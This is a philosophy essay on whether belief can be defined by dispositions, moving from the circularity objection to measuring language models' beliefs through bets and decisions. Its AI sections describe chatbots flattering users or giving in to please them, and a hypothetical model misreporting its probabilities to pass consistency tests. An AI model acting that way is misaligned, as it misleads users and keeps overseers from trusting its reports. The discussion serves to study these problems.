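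The scientific defense is the most modest of the three, since Schwitzgebel claims only that superficialism is "not unattractive" on scientific grounds. He also thinks ordinary ideas about the mind are a confused mixture, so an account based on them may inherit some of the confusion. In his earliest statement of the account, he allowed that neuroscientists might one day discover a specific neural basis for each belief, or replace talk of belief altogether. He added that his approach would be no less useful now even if such developments later made it obsolete.

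## Can belief be defined by dispositions without presupposing desires and other beliefs?

Schwitzgebel's stereotype for the belief that there is beer in the fridge includes looking in the fridge *when one wants a beer*. This clause is compatible with his account, but not with a definition of belief by outward behavior alone, because wanting a beer is a state of mind. If a behaviorist then defines wanting a beer as being disposed to go where one believes the beer is, he has defined belief by desire and desire by belief. This is the circularity objection to traditional dispositionalism. According to *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* (Schlosser, 2020), philosophers widely regard it as the most devastating problem for behaviorism.

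### The umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with an umbrella. A behaviorist might begin with this definition:

S believes that it is raining if and only if S would take an umbrella when going out.

Some people enjoy walking in the rain and leave their umbrellas at home even though they know it is raining. So the behaviorist adds a clause: S would take an umbrella *if S wanted to stay dry*. This is still wrong about a visitor from the desert who wants to stay dry but has only seen umbrellas used as sunshades and assumes that water would come straight through. She runs from doorway to doorway without one. So the behaviorist adds *and believed that umbrellas keep rain off*.

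A cellist may meet both conditions and still leave his umbrella behind because he needs both hands for his instrument. So the definition also needs *and had no stronger desire that the umbrella would frustrate*. Someone else may meet all three conditions and walk past the umbrella because she mistakes it for a walking stick, so the definition must also include *and recognized the umbrella as an umbrella*.

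The original definition contained no mental words, but it was false. Each correction made it more accurate by adding a mental word, and one of these was "believed", the word the behaviorist set out to define. He can't avoid this by writing "if umbrellas keep rain off", because the visitor's behavior depends on what she thinks umbrellas do. He also can't replace "wanted to stay dry" with a description of behavior, because people who want to stay dry take umbrellas when they *believe* it is raining, so the description would have to mention belief too.

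### Jones and his aunt

Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), worked through a similar series of corrections. He was defending a thesis he took from the philosopher Franz Brentano, that psychological states are directed at objects in a way that nothing merely physical is. James can believe there are tigers in India whether or not there are any, but he can't shoot a tiger unless there is one. Chisholm called sentences like the one about James's belief "intentional". He claimed that we need such sentences, or special technical terms, to describe minds, but not to describe anything else. People say that a cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12, but they could say instead that pressing certain keys will make it produce a slip marked "12". Chisholm doubted that anyone could replace the sentence about James's belief in the same way.

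Chisholm thought expectation was the state most likely to prove him wrong, because it is one of the simplest intentional states. On the definition he considered, a person expects an event if he is in a bodily state that the event would fulfill or that its absence would disrupt. Fulfillment might be what psychologists call reinforcement, and disruption might be a kind of shock. He granted that this definition could work for a dog that hears a bell and expects food.

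The definition fails for Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railroad station within twenty-five minutes. His state may not be fulfilled if he meets her but takes her for someone else, and it may be fulfilled if he meets a stranger and takes her for his aunt. So the definition has to mention whom Jones *takes* the woman to be. It also has to mention where he *believes* he is, because he will be surprised to see his aunt at the railroad station if he believes he is at the bus terminal. And if he isn't concerned about his aunt, meeting or missing her may have little effect on him. We could add that he is *looking for* her, but this is another intentional expression, and a more pressing desire might still distract him.

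A person who believes P will usually say so, but Chisholm objected that defining belief through speech requires explaining what the words mean without mentioning belief. Rudolf Carnap had proposed that a word's meaning for a speaker is the condition an object must fulfill for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. But suppose Karl, who speaks German, mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it "Hund". By Carnap's definition, the fox fulfills the condition for "Hund". Counting only what Karl says more often than not doesn't help if this is the only fox he ever meets, because it would then follow that foxes aren't what he means by "Fuchs". The obvious correction is that Karl applies "Hund" to whatever he *believes* to be a dog, but this mentions belief again.

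These definitions all fail because Jones responds to the situation as he takes it to be, and a definition that mentions only the actual situation will be wrong whenever he is mistaken. The cases don't prove that every behavioral definition must fail. Chisholm claimed only that there was some justification for accepting Brentano's thesis until someone produced a definition that worked.

### The gardener and Dr. Johnson

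Peter Geach raised a similar objection to Ryle in *Mental Acts*, also published in 1957. Ryle had described a gardener who expects rain, so he leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. As Place reports in a study of Ryle's critics, Geach pointed out that this counts as rain-expecting behavior only if we assume that the gardener wants the garden to do well. A disgruntled servant who wanted to ruin it might behave very differently. Geach's other example was Samuel Johnson's penance in Uttoxeter marketplace, which Johnson may have begun by standing bareheaded and waiting for a threatened shower. Nobody could recognize this as expecting rain without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

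Place notes that Geach mentioned only wants, although others have added that we also need to know what a person believes about means to ends. Place does not think this refutes Ryle. By Ohm's law, the current in a wire depends on both the voltage across it and its resistance, so neither alone is enough to predict the current. Beliefs and desires could similarly be two kinds of disposition that produce behavior only in combination.

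The comparison is a good answer to the objection that beliefs cannot be dispositions because no particular action follows from a belief alone. It is less useful for defining belief in behavioral terms. An electrician can find a wire's resistance by connecting it to a battery of known voltage. A behaviorist has no such known quantity to start from, because he can't infer Johnson's desires from his behavior without assuming something about his beliefs.

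### A circle and an endless list

The umbrella definition also needs more exceptions than anyone could list. Even a woman who wants to stay dry won't take her umbrella if someone has chained it to the stand, if the door is on fire, or if a falling tile has knocked her out. These exceptions can all be described without mentioning a state of mind, so a definition that included only exceptions like them would be endless but not circular. Defining believing P as being disposed to do what people who believe P do, by contrast, is circular but not endless.

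Schlosser, following the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, notes that the objection can be framed as either an endless list of conditions or a circle, because the list would inevitably include mental conditions. He considers the circle more fundamental. It suggests that we can't say what any mental state is without mentioning others, whereas an endless list might show only that a definition is too long to write down.

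Ryle and Schwitzgebel both accept an endless list of dispositions, which is harmless as long as people know how to continue it. But knowing how to continue the list doesn't remove the circularity of defining belief in terms of desires and other beliefs, if the aim is to explain belief to someone who has no mental concepts yet.

### From "would do" to "is disposed to do"

A defender might blame the trouble on the word "would", since even a packed glass that would survive a blow is fragile. Schlosser considers the suggestion that behaviorists should stop trying to analyze dispositions and write:

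S believes P if and only if S is *disposed* to assert P when asked.

This accounts for the Muscovite, who may still be disposed to say what he thinks of the purges even though he would not say it.

Schlosser answers that a belief's connection with desire is part of what a belief is. For example, wanting to conceal a belief can keep a person from expressing it. Schlosser therefore considers an account that leaves out this connection incomplete, even if nobody can find a counterexample to it.

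The umbrella case shows the same thing more simply. The woman who loves rain believes that it is raining, yet she has no disposition to take an umbrella, not even a blocked one. The new wording, like the old one, therefore wrongly implies that she lacks the belief. A behaviorist could say that she is disposed to take an umbrella *if she wants to stay dry*, but then the definition again uses a mental word, "wants".

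### The cost of giving up reduction

The circularity objection is a problem for attempts to replace statements about belief with statements about outward behavior, but it does not show that beliefs aren't dispositions. Marcus's definition openly mentions desires, and Schwitzgebel describes the phenomenal dispositions in his account as irreducible, so neither has to eliminate mental terms. A liberal dispositionalist can say that someone who believes that it is raining is disposed to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry and thinks an umbrella will help, without defining that desire or that further belief in terms of behavior.

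An account like this can still be informative, as long as the mental states it mentions don't include the belief it is trying to explain. We can explain buying by its connection with selling in much the same way.

Philosophers who hoped to show that the mind is wholly physical have more reason to be disappointed with liberal dispositionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this hope drove much of the work on belief from the 1960s through the 1980s. Liberal dispositionalism is compatible with the view that the mind is wholly physical but does little to support it, because it connects belief to other mental states without establishing that those states are physical. It therefore doesn't explain how a purely physical thing could have beliefs.

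### Defining belief and desire together

The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker tried to keep the reduction by defining belief and desire as a pair. In slightly simplified form, the two definitions in his book *Inquiry* (1984) are:

S desires P if and only if S is disposed to do what would tend to bring P about if S's beliefs were true.

S believes P if and only if S is disposed to do what would tend to satisfy S's desires if P and S's other beliefs were true.

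The woman with the umbrella fits both. She is disposed to take it, and taking it would tend to keep her dry if it were raining and umbrellas kept rain off. The woman who loves rain also fits both. She leaves her umbrella behind, which would satisfy her desire to get wet if it were raining.

The reference to other beliefs is important. In 1946, Braithwaite proposed that a person believes P if he acts in a way that will tend to satisfy his "springs of action" if P is true, and won't if P is false. Chisholm objected that people have gone over Niagara Falls wishing to survive and correctly believing that the water at the bottom is deep. Going over had no tendency to keep them alive, so on Braithwaite's definition they didn't believe that the water was deep. Stalnaker's version can allow for the belief, because these people presumably also falsely believed that deep water would break their fall.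 If both beliefs had been true, going over the falls would have been a reasonable way to get what they wanted.

Stalnaker defines belief partly in terms of desire, and desire partly in terms of belief, so a dispositionalist has to judge an agent by its total pattern of behavior, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do. Neither state then has to be identified first, but different pairs of beliefs and desires can fit the same behavior. Suppose a woman always takes her umbrella when it rains. She may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off, or she may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas soak whoever stands under them. We could watch what else she does, such as whether she changes out of wet clothes, but we could explain that too by crediting her with more strange beliefs. The problem is worse for a system whose goals nobody knows.

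Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, explains that Stalnaker added a second condition, about what causes a belief. To believe P, a person must be in a state that, under optimal conditions, she would be in only if P were true, and would be in because P, or something that entails P, was true. In this sense her state indicates P, as a tree's rings indicate its age. This counts against the strange belief about umbrellas, since a woman who has stayed dry under them for years is unlikely to be in a state that indicates that umbrellas soak people. But Stalnaker's full theory is therefore not strictly dispositional, because it defines belief partly by its causes and not only by its effects.

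This approach has another problem, which arises because Stalnaker describes what people believe using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. As Pettit explains in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* (1998), we find the set of worlds in which a person's behavior would best satisfy her desires, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. But 3 times 17 is 51 in every possible world, so everyone believes it, including people who have never done the sum and the builder who ordered 61 tiles. Stanley remarks that on this view there is only one mathematical truth, which we all know because we know that 0 = 0.

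Stalnaker accepted this result and tried to explain away the apparent counterexamples. He argued that beliefs guide action by distinguishing between possibilities, and a truth that holds in every possibility doesn't distinguish between any of them. Pettit instead required that the person also be disposed to reason in a way that fits P. Someone who has never done the sum may lack this disposition. The requirement is sensible, but reasoning is a mental activity, so a behaviorist can't simply add it to a definition of belief.

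### A Ramsey sentence for the umbrella

In 1972, the American philosopher David Lewis showed how to define all the mental terms of a theory at once. He used a device named after Frank Ramsey, which philosophers of science had already applied to unobservable things. For example, instead of saying that electrons have properties F and G, we can say that there is something that has F and G. This describes the thing by its properties without using the word "electron".

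We can do the same for the umbrella. Start with a small theory that uses three mental terms: the belief that it is raining, the desire to stay dry, and the belief that umbrellas keep rain off. The theory consists of claims about what tends to cause these states and what they tend to cause. Now replace the three terms with the variables x, y and z, and put "there is" (written ∃) in front of each:

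∃x ∃y ∃z [
rain on the skin tends to cause x,
and a soaking on a cold day tends to cause y,
and rain running off an umbrella overhead tends to cause z,
and x, y and z together tend to cause a person who is going out to pick up an umbrella,
and x and y without z tend to cause a person to stay indoors ]

In words, people have three kinds of internal state. Rain on the skin tends to cause the first, a cold soaking tends to cause the second, and shelter under an umbrella tends to cause the third. Someone who is in all three states and is going out tends to pick up an umbrella, while someone in only the first two tends to stay at home. The sentence contains no mental words, such as "believes" or "wants".

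If we write U(x, y, z) for everything inside the brackets, the definitions are:

S believes that it is raining if and only if ∃x ∃y ∃z [U(x, y, z) and S is in x].

S wants to stay dry if and only if ∃x ∃y ∃z [U(x, y, z) and S is in y].

A third definition, with "S is in z", covers the belief that umbrellas keep rain off. The three states depend on each other, but nobody has to understand one of the mental words before the others. The woman who loves rain is no longer a counterexample. She is in x but not in y, so the theory doesn't predict that she will pick up an umbrella.

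This removes the circularity but not the endless list. The five claims don't cover the cellist, so a serious theory would need more variables for the desires and beliefs that might interfere, and it isn't obvious where the list would end. The word "tends" allows for some exceptions without listing them. The method also came too late to help traditional dispositionalism, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, had largely gone out of fashion before philosophers widely discussed the method.

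### Can a behaviorist use the same device?

Functionalists readily adopted Ramsey sentences because they already thought of mental states as internal states with certain causes and effects. Philosophers generally agreed that behaviorists couldn't use them. Behaviorists talked about what the whole person would do and rejected inner mental states, so the variables x, y and z seemed to have nothing to stand for.

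Schlosser proposes that they stand for the causal bases of dispositions. The causal basis of a disposition is the property that interacts with the trigger to produce the manifestation, such as the molecular structure of a fragile glass. We can ascribe a disposition to a whole thing even when only part of it contains the basis. A wine glass is fragile even if its foot is sturdy, and a person is disposed to fall asleep when tired even though the makeup of her toes is irrelevant.

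Causal bases can also interfere with each other. In Schlosser's example, someone is disposed to fall asleep when tired and to become nervous and alert after too much coffee. If he is tired and has drunk a lot of coffee, the basis of the second disposition may keep him from falling asleep. A desire to conceal a belief could similarly block its expression. Schlosser thinks philosophers overlooked this solution because they treated dispositions as conditional statements about the whole person, which don't mention causal bases and so can't explain how one disposition blocks another.

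The solution works only if dispositions have causal bases, and not every dispositionalist will grant this. According to Place, C. B. Martin recalled that Ryle agreed with a colleague who thought some mental dispositions might have no further basis. Owens would object too, because he denies that ascribing a disposition picks out an inner cause. Schlosser's definition would also imply that the alien Rudolfo had no beliefs if he had all the dispositions of a tax lawyer but nothing inside him that could serve as their bases. Dispositionalists who value their theory because it ignores what is inside Rudolfo would lose part of its appeal by accepting this definition.

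### Dispositionalism or functionalism?

Schlosser denies that his behaviorist has become a functionalist. He says behaviorists and functionalists can both refer to internal states, but functionalists also allow these states to be representations. Behaviorists ascribe beliefs only to the whole person, because of that person's behavioral dispositions. This definition of functionalism is narrower than the usual one, which doesn't require functionalists to treat mental states as representations. On the usual definition, anyone who defines belief with the umbrella sentence is a functionalist, whatever they think about representations.

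He may also be a dispositionalist, since dispositionalism can be a form of functionalism that defines belief only by its effects. But the first three lines of the umbrella sentence also mention causes. If we delete them, x and y become interchangeable, because the remaining lines describe only what x and y do together and don't distinguish believing that it is raining from wanting to stay dry. A dispositionalist must therefore add more effects. For example, y without x might tend to make a person walk around a lawn sprinkler on a sunny day, whereas x without y would not. Enough of these additions may distinguish the states without mentioning their causes, and the resulting definition would be both functionalist and dispositionalist.

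Although Schlosser thinks behaviorists can avoid the circularity, he rejects behaviorism for other reasons. One is that people often want an outcome before they have any idea how to achieve it. A woman may intend to move to another town before she has a plan, and Schlosser argues that no particular behavior then corresponds to her intention. The Ramsey sentence can't use her beliefs about how to move to identify one, because she doesn't have any such beliefs yet.

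A dispositionalist can reply that she is already disposed to look for a way of moving, and to take a suitable one if she learns of it. She might read housing advertisements that she would otherwise ignore. This disposition is complicated, but Stalnaker's definition of desire allows for it because the definition mentions the outcome without specifying the actions.

Schlosser's other objection concerns silent speech and mental images. When someone silently tells herself that it is raining, this seems to manifest her belief, but it isn't outward behavior. Schlosser argues that behaviorists can't accommodate such events, because they recognize only dispositions and the behavior that manifests them. Liberal dispositionalists can, since they count silent speech among the manifestations of belief. They also have less need of the Ramsey sentence, because they don't try to define belief without mental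 words.

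## Can a model's beliefs be identified when its goals are unclear?

Chisholm's circle rarely causes trouble in everyday life, because people have a fair idea of what other people want. When a woman opens her umbrella, we assume that she wants to stay dry and conclude that she thinks it is raining. Conversation works the same way. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing* that people usually ask a question because they want to know the answer and think the listener can tell them. We sometimes guess wrong about what a particular person wants, but there are usually only a few likely possibilities.

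A language model's answers could serve several goals. Suppose a user shows a chatbot her plan for a bakery, and it replies that the bakery will probably succeed. If the chatbot's goal is accuracy, the reply is good evidence that it believes this. If its goal is her approval, it might give the same reply about a plan it expected to fail. The company that runs the chatbot may have instructed it to encourage customers. Or the user may have asked it earlier to play a cheerful investor, in which case the reply expresses the character's opinion.

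Knowing how engineers train a model isn't enough to determine which goal it has. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, and that the later stage of training in effect rewards telling people what they want to hear. Training on problems with automatic checks does reward correct answers, but nobody can automatically check a judgment about whether a bakery will succeed.

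The user could tell the chatbot that the plan belongs to a rival. If it then criticizes the plan, its earlier praise was poor evidence of what it believed, since the plan is the same. But the criticism may be just as much an attempt to please her, so she still doesn't know what the chatbot believes about the bakery.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach in "What does ChatGPT want?" (2025). Under their definition, quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. We therefore have to test a belief and a desire together, as with Stalnaker's paired definitions. The hypothesis that the chatbot thinks the plan is good and wants to be accurate predicts its reply, but so does the hypothesis that it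 thinks the plan is bad and wants to please. To choose between them, we need situations in which they predict different behavior.

### Two bettors who look alike

Bets show precisely how a difference in goals can hide a difference in belief. Let E be the event that the home team wins tonight. A bet on E pays r points if E happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. Let p be the bettor's degree of belief in E, from 0 for certainty that it won't happen to 1 for certainty that it will. Many bettors mind losing a point more than they enjoy winning one, so let L be the weight they give to losses. A bettor accepts when the expected gain is greater than the weighted expected loss:

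p × r > L × (1 − p), or equivalently r > L(1 − p)/p.

Ann thinks the team will probably win (p = 0.6) but hates losing (L = 3.5). Ben thinks it will probably lose (p = 0.3) and gives losses and gains the same weight (L = 1). Ann accepts bets when r exceeds 3.5 × 0.4/0.6, and Ben accepts them when r exceeds 0.7/0.3. Both thresholds are about 2.33, so Ann and Ben will respond identically to every bet on E, although they disagree about who will win.

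A bet against E pays r points if the team fails to win and loses 1 point if it wins. A bettor accepts this when r exceeds Lp/(1 − p), and here Ann and Ben differ:

| Bettor | Belief in E (p) | Weight on losses (L) | Bets on E when r exceeds | Bets against E when r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 3.5 | 2.33 | 5.25 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.43 |

An observer who knows both switching points can calculate p and L. Multiplying them gives L², and dividing the second by the first gives the square of p/(1 − p). For Ann, 2.33 × 5.25 is 12.25, so L is 3.5, and 5.25/2.33 is 2.25, so p/(1 − p) is 1.5 and p is 0.6. The observer can work out both Ann's belief and her attitude to losses without knowing either in advance.

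The calculation assumes that a point is worth the same to Ann whoever wins. Suppose a third bettor, Cara, agrees with Ben that p is 0.3 and shares Ann's L of 3.5. But she has promised to pay for a party if the team wins, so any point she gains or loses if it wins matters 3.5 times as much to her. She switches at 2.33 and 5.25, just as Ann does. We could find out about the party by asking Cara or watching her shop for it. A chatbot that wants a user's approval might similarly care more about outcomes the user hopes for, and that preference would be harder to discover.

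### Betting against one's own forecast

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told seven models what to aim for, then compared each model's bets with its confidence. They measured confidence by asking the model to state it, by reading the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, or, in some experiments, by sampling the model's answer many times.

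The first test used a fair coin. The market gave heads a probability of 25 percent, and each model had $100 and was told to maximize a stated utility. Six of the seven models bet on the right side every time, so they could do the basic task. The models then bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after their training data ended. The prompts gave the market's probability and stressed that the bets should match the model's beliefs. Even so, no model bet on the side its own confidence favored more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the opposite side.

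A model might reasonably revise its forecast when it sees the market's probability. But if it thinks E is 70 percent likely and the market's probability is 50 percent, any compromise between the two is still above 50 percent, so it should still bet on E. Giving the market some weight therefore can't explain why a model would switch to betting against E.

Something fairly stable was guiding the bets. When Pal and colleagues changed the stated goal from maximizing money to maximizing its logarithm, which favors smaller bets, the sides the models took under the two goals had a correlation of around 90 percent. The models may have been pursuing a goal other than the stated ones, such as picking the winner. Suppose a model thinks E is 60 percent likely and the market price implies 80 percent. The model should bet against E if it wants to make money, but on E if it wants to pick the winner. The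 coin test would not have revealed a preference for picking winners, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely to win.

Two other experiments didn't require any assumption about how confident a model should be before it acts. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. They might reasonably differ in how readily they searched, but each should have searched more often when it was less confident. For most models this relation was only moderate, and for some combinations of model and measure there was almost none. In the other experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models were somewhat more likely to stand by answers they were confident in, but they sometimes gave these up and defended answers they doubted. Here too, a wish for approval could explain some of the behavior, since giving in can please a user.

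Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Across the experiments, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17. A model's forecasts can therefore be well calibrated even if they don't reliably predict what the model will do.

Pal and colleagues suggest two explanations and think both probably contribute. Their measures of confidence may miss whatever guides the model's actions, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives the first explanation some independent support. It concludes that a model may express high confidence in an answer because it is prepared to commit to it, even when the answer is wrong. If so, a model's reported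 confidence partly describes what it will do next.

A third explanation is that models don't adopt the goals they are given. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models to avoid penalties. The models mostly kept answering even when penalties were high, and lost far more than if they had abstained whenever their stated confidence was low. An observer who assumed that the models cared about the penalty would conclude that they were sure of their answers. A better explanation may be that training had made them so inclined to answer that stating a penalty made little difference.

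### Testing a report without assuming a goal

Economists studying beliefs often pay people for accurate forecasts, assuming that people want more money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) think a comparable assumption about a language model would be hard to justify, and it is difficult to offer a model a credible reward. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, they therefore ask whether any goals could make sense of a model's decisions, given the probabilities it reports.

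They don't require the model to be perfectly rational. Let qₐ be the probability that an agent takes action a, and let EU(a) be the expected value of that action given its beliefs and goals. A near-rational agent chooses its probabilities to maximize

Σ qₐ × EU(a) − C(q),

where the first part is the average expected value of what it does, and C is a cost that can discourage it from always choosing the best action. With different choices of C, the formula covers agents that make random errors and agents that are reluctant to depart from a habit.

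The agent's goals may concern only what it does and whether the patient is ill, not the evidence itself. Without this restriction, every possible pattern of decisions would pass, because a goal about the evidence could always explain it. For example, a model might diagnose heart disease in patients over fifty because that is its goal, whether or not it believes they have the disease.

Yamin and colleagues derive two tests. The first is that the reported probability should contain everything the model's decisions reveal about the truth. Suppose a model reports a 30 percent chance of heart disease for each of a hundred patients but diagnoses it in only twenty. If those twenty turn out to be ill more often than the other eighty, the decisions drew on information missing from the reports. The second test is that as the reported probability rises, the model's choices should shift toward actions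 that are relatively better if the patient is ill. When the medical question has only two possible answers, this means we can give each action a value dₐ, for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when he is healthy, such that the average Σ qₐdₐ never falls as the reported probability rises. Here qₐ is the share of patients with a given reported probability for whom the model chooses action a.

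A model could pass the first test alone by reporting random numbers and acting at random. But if it passes both, some near-rational agent with those beliefs could have produced the same reports and decisions.

The study used 200 cases for each of four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. Each model reported a probability in one conversation. In another, it diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or declined to diagnose.

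All sixteen combinations of model and problem failed the first test, although some of the failures were small. Knowing the decision in addition to the report reduced the error in predicting a patient's condition by an average of about 5 percent for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15 percent for Llama. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with a weaker version in which choices never move the wrong way, and one, Llama on fever, clearly failed.

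A model can fail the first test without withholding information. If its reports vary randomly around a stable estimate and its decisions follow that estimate, the decisions will contain information that the reports lack. A person asked for an exact percentage might also give answers that vary in this way.

Yamin and colleagues say that passing both tests is closer to "failing to falsify" a report than to proving it true, and that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass. A simple deception could pass too. Suppose a model always reported half the probability it acted on. The patients would stay in the same order, from least to most likely to be ill, so the halved reports would pass both tests whenever the original probabilities would. An observer could explain why the model diagnosed illness so often at such low reported probabilities by supposing that it put great weight on not missing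 an illness. Because the tests allow for any goals, they can show that a report is wrong, but they can't determine what the model believes instead.

### Stating the payoffs

Smolin and Wilder go back to telling the model what to aim for. They assume that for each case a hidden number z, between 0 and 1, represents the model's degree of belief. Each answer reflects z imperfectly, so they don't treat any single answer as the model's belief. They then ask how well z predicts everything else the model says and does about the case.

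The experiment used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, models read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read part of a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

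Smolin and Wilder used sixteen prompts for each case. In three, they asked how likely the event was, once as a number, once on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice among five ranges. In another, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, without stating any payoffs. In the other twelve, they stated the payoffs or the rule to follow, in three different ways. For example, they might tell the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 10 percent, say that missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient, or offer a bet that gained nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one if he didn't. Someone who wants the best average result should screen or take the bet in all three when the probability is above 10 percent. The twelve prompts made up four such sets, with thresholds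 of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 percent.

A single number could encode almost any behavior if the rule for decoding it were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore used a very simple rule for decisions:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z, with β greater than 0.

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief makes the action more likely. The constants α and β can differ between prompts but are the same for every case under a given prompt.

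After fitting the rule, they used a model's three probability answers about a new case to infer z and predict its thirteen decisions. They also predicted the probability answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of case pairs ranked in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing a more flexible rule made almost no difference.

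For the strongest models, the predictions also remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule to two of the three domains and applied it to the third, or did the same with the three ways of stating the payoffs. The reported probability alone gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance they got from all the other answers. These results are much more favorable than Pal and colleagues', but the models are newer and the measure is different. Concordance measures whether a model is more willing to act in cases it considers more likely, not whether it acts at the right odds.

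To check the odds, Smolin and Wilder estimated the value of z at which a model was equally likely to act or not and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they used to illustrate this, came closest to the stated thresholds. Weaker models showed framing effects, responding differently to equivalent ways of stating the payoffs. They often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the action as a bet.

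Ann would do the same. If a prompt told her to act when the probability was at least 33.3 percent, she could follow the rule. But because she hates losing, she would accept the equivalent bet, with r = 2, only if she thought E was more than 64 percent likely. An apparently confused belief could therefore be a stable belief combined with an aversion to losing bets. Smolin and Wilder similarly note that risk aversion could explain different behavior in betting contexts.

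Ann's and Ben's bets alone couldn't have distinguished them. Every bet was on the event, with r equal to 2, 4, 9 or 19, and both bettors would decline the bet at 2 and accept the rest. Prompts with a stated threshold would distinguish them if they follow instructions, because at 33.3 percent Ann should act and Ben shouldn't. Their reported probabilities would also distinguish them if they report honestly. In Smolin and Wilder's analysis, the reported number also sets the scale for z, so the estimate depends in part on the model's self-report.

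The consistency of each of the strongest models' answers makes these assumptions more plausible, since a model that reported one probability and acted on another would tend to miss the stated thresholds. It is good evidence that such models can combine a fairly stable estimate with whatever payoffs a prompt supplies, but weaker evidence about what they pursue when nobody states the payoffs or when the user clearly hopes for a particular answer. A model playing a cautious doctor might also report the doctor's probabilities and make the doctor's decisions, and its answers would be just as consistent.

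We could apply the same method to the bakery. The user could ask the chatbot whether a bank should lend her the money if the bank would lose four times as much from a failed bakery as it would earn from a successful one. If the chatbot cares only about the bank's average profit and advises against the loan, it must put the chance of success at 80 percent or less. If it recommends the loan, it may think the bakery is likely enough to succeed, or it may still be trying to please her.

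### Different reasoning, different answers

A model that reasons before it answers may reach different conclusions each time it considers the same case. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For 30 cases in each domain, they had each model write five passages of reasoning per case, without asking for a number. They then restarted the model five times from the end of each passage and asked for a probability each time.

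Answers that followed the same passage were more alike than answers that followed different ones. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case depended on which passage it had written. In a second experiment, the model answered all sixteen questions after each of twenty passages. Answers that followed one passage helped predict answers that followed another, but predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same passage. The model's estimate seems to depend partly on its training and partly on how it happened to reason, which matters for whether the believer is the model or the instance.

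It also affects how we should interpret a mismatch between a model's reports and its actions. Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations so that one wouldn't influence the other, and Pal and colleagues did the same in their search experiment. If the model reasoned differently in the two conversations, it may have acted consistently with the estimate it held in each. This is probably not the whole explanation, because *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a gap between belief and action even when a model has already stated its estimate.

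### Would a risk calculator pass?

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief. They claim only that attributing beliefs to strong models is a useful way to describe and predict what they do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) is similarly cautious and uses words such as "belief" and "preference" to describe measured behavior and internal representations.

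The skeptic might point to a simple medical calculator that computes a patient's risk of kidney disease from his age and blood pressure, and recommends screening if the risk is above the threshold the doctor enters. Its reports and recommendations would fit together perfectly, and one number would predict them all, but few people would say the calculator believes the patient is ill.

A dispositionalist can reply that the calculator has only a tiny part of the pattern. It can't play Werewolf or understand a bet described in ordinary English. A strong language model can do both, and the same simple rule predicts its choices in each domain. But even the model's sixteen answers about a patient are all judgments or choices about a single yes-or-no question, made once and in writing. Someone who believed that the patient was ill would also be disposed to ask about his symptoms, change her mind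 when a test came back negative, and remember the diagnosis when he later asked for a painkiller that can damage the kidneys.

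## Can one belief be singled out if every disposition depends on many?

Someone who believes that a patient has kidney disease will withhold a painkiller that can damage the kidneys, but only if she knows what the painkiller does and wants the patient to get better. The other dispositions that go with her belief depend on further beliefs and desires in the same way. According to the holism objection, this means that no disposition belongs to one belief alone. If so, a dispositionalist can't say what a particular belief consists in, or what two people who share it have in common when their other beliefs and desires differ.

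The circularity objection is different, because it faults a definition of belief for using mental words. A liberal dispositionalist can use mental words freely, but she still has to say which dispositions go with believing P. Defining all the mental states together, as Lewis did, doesn't solve this problem either, because it identifies each belief by its place in a network, and a person with a different network may have nothing in the same place.

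### The winning ticket

Owens gives the example of believing that this week's winning lottery numbers are 4, 7, 14, 34, 35 and 40. Most people who believe this are disposed to conclude that they have lost again, feel slightly deflated and throw away their tickets. The winner, about one in fourteen million of them, is disposed to feel elated, phone her friends and conclude that she can afford to give up work.

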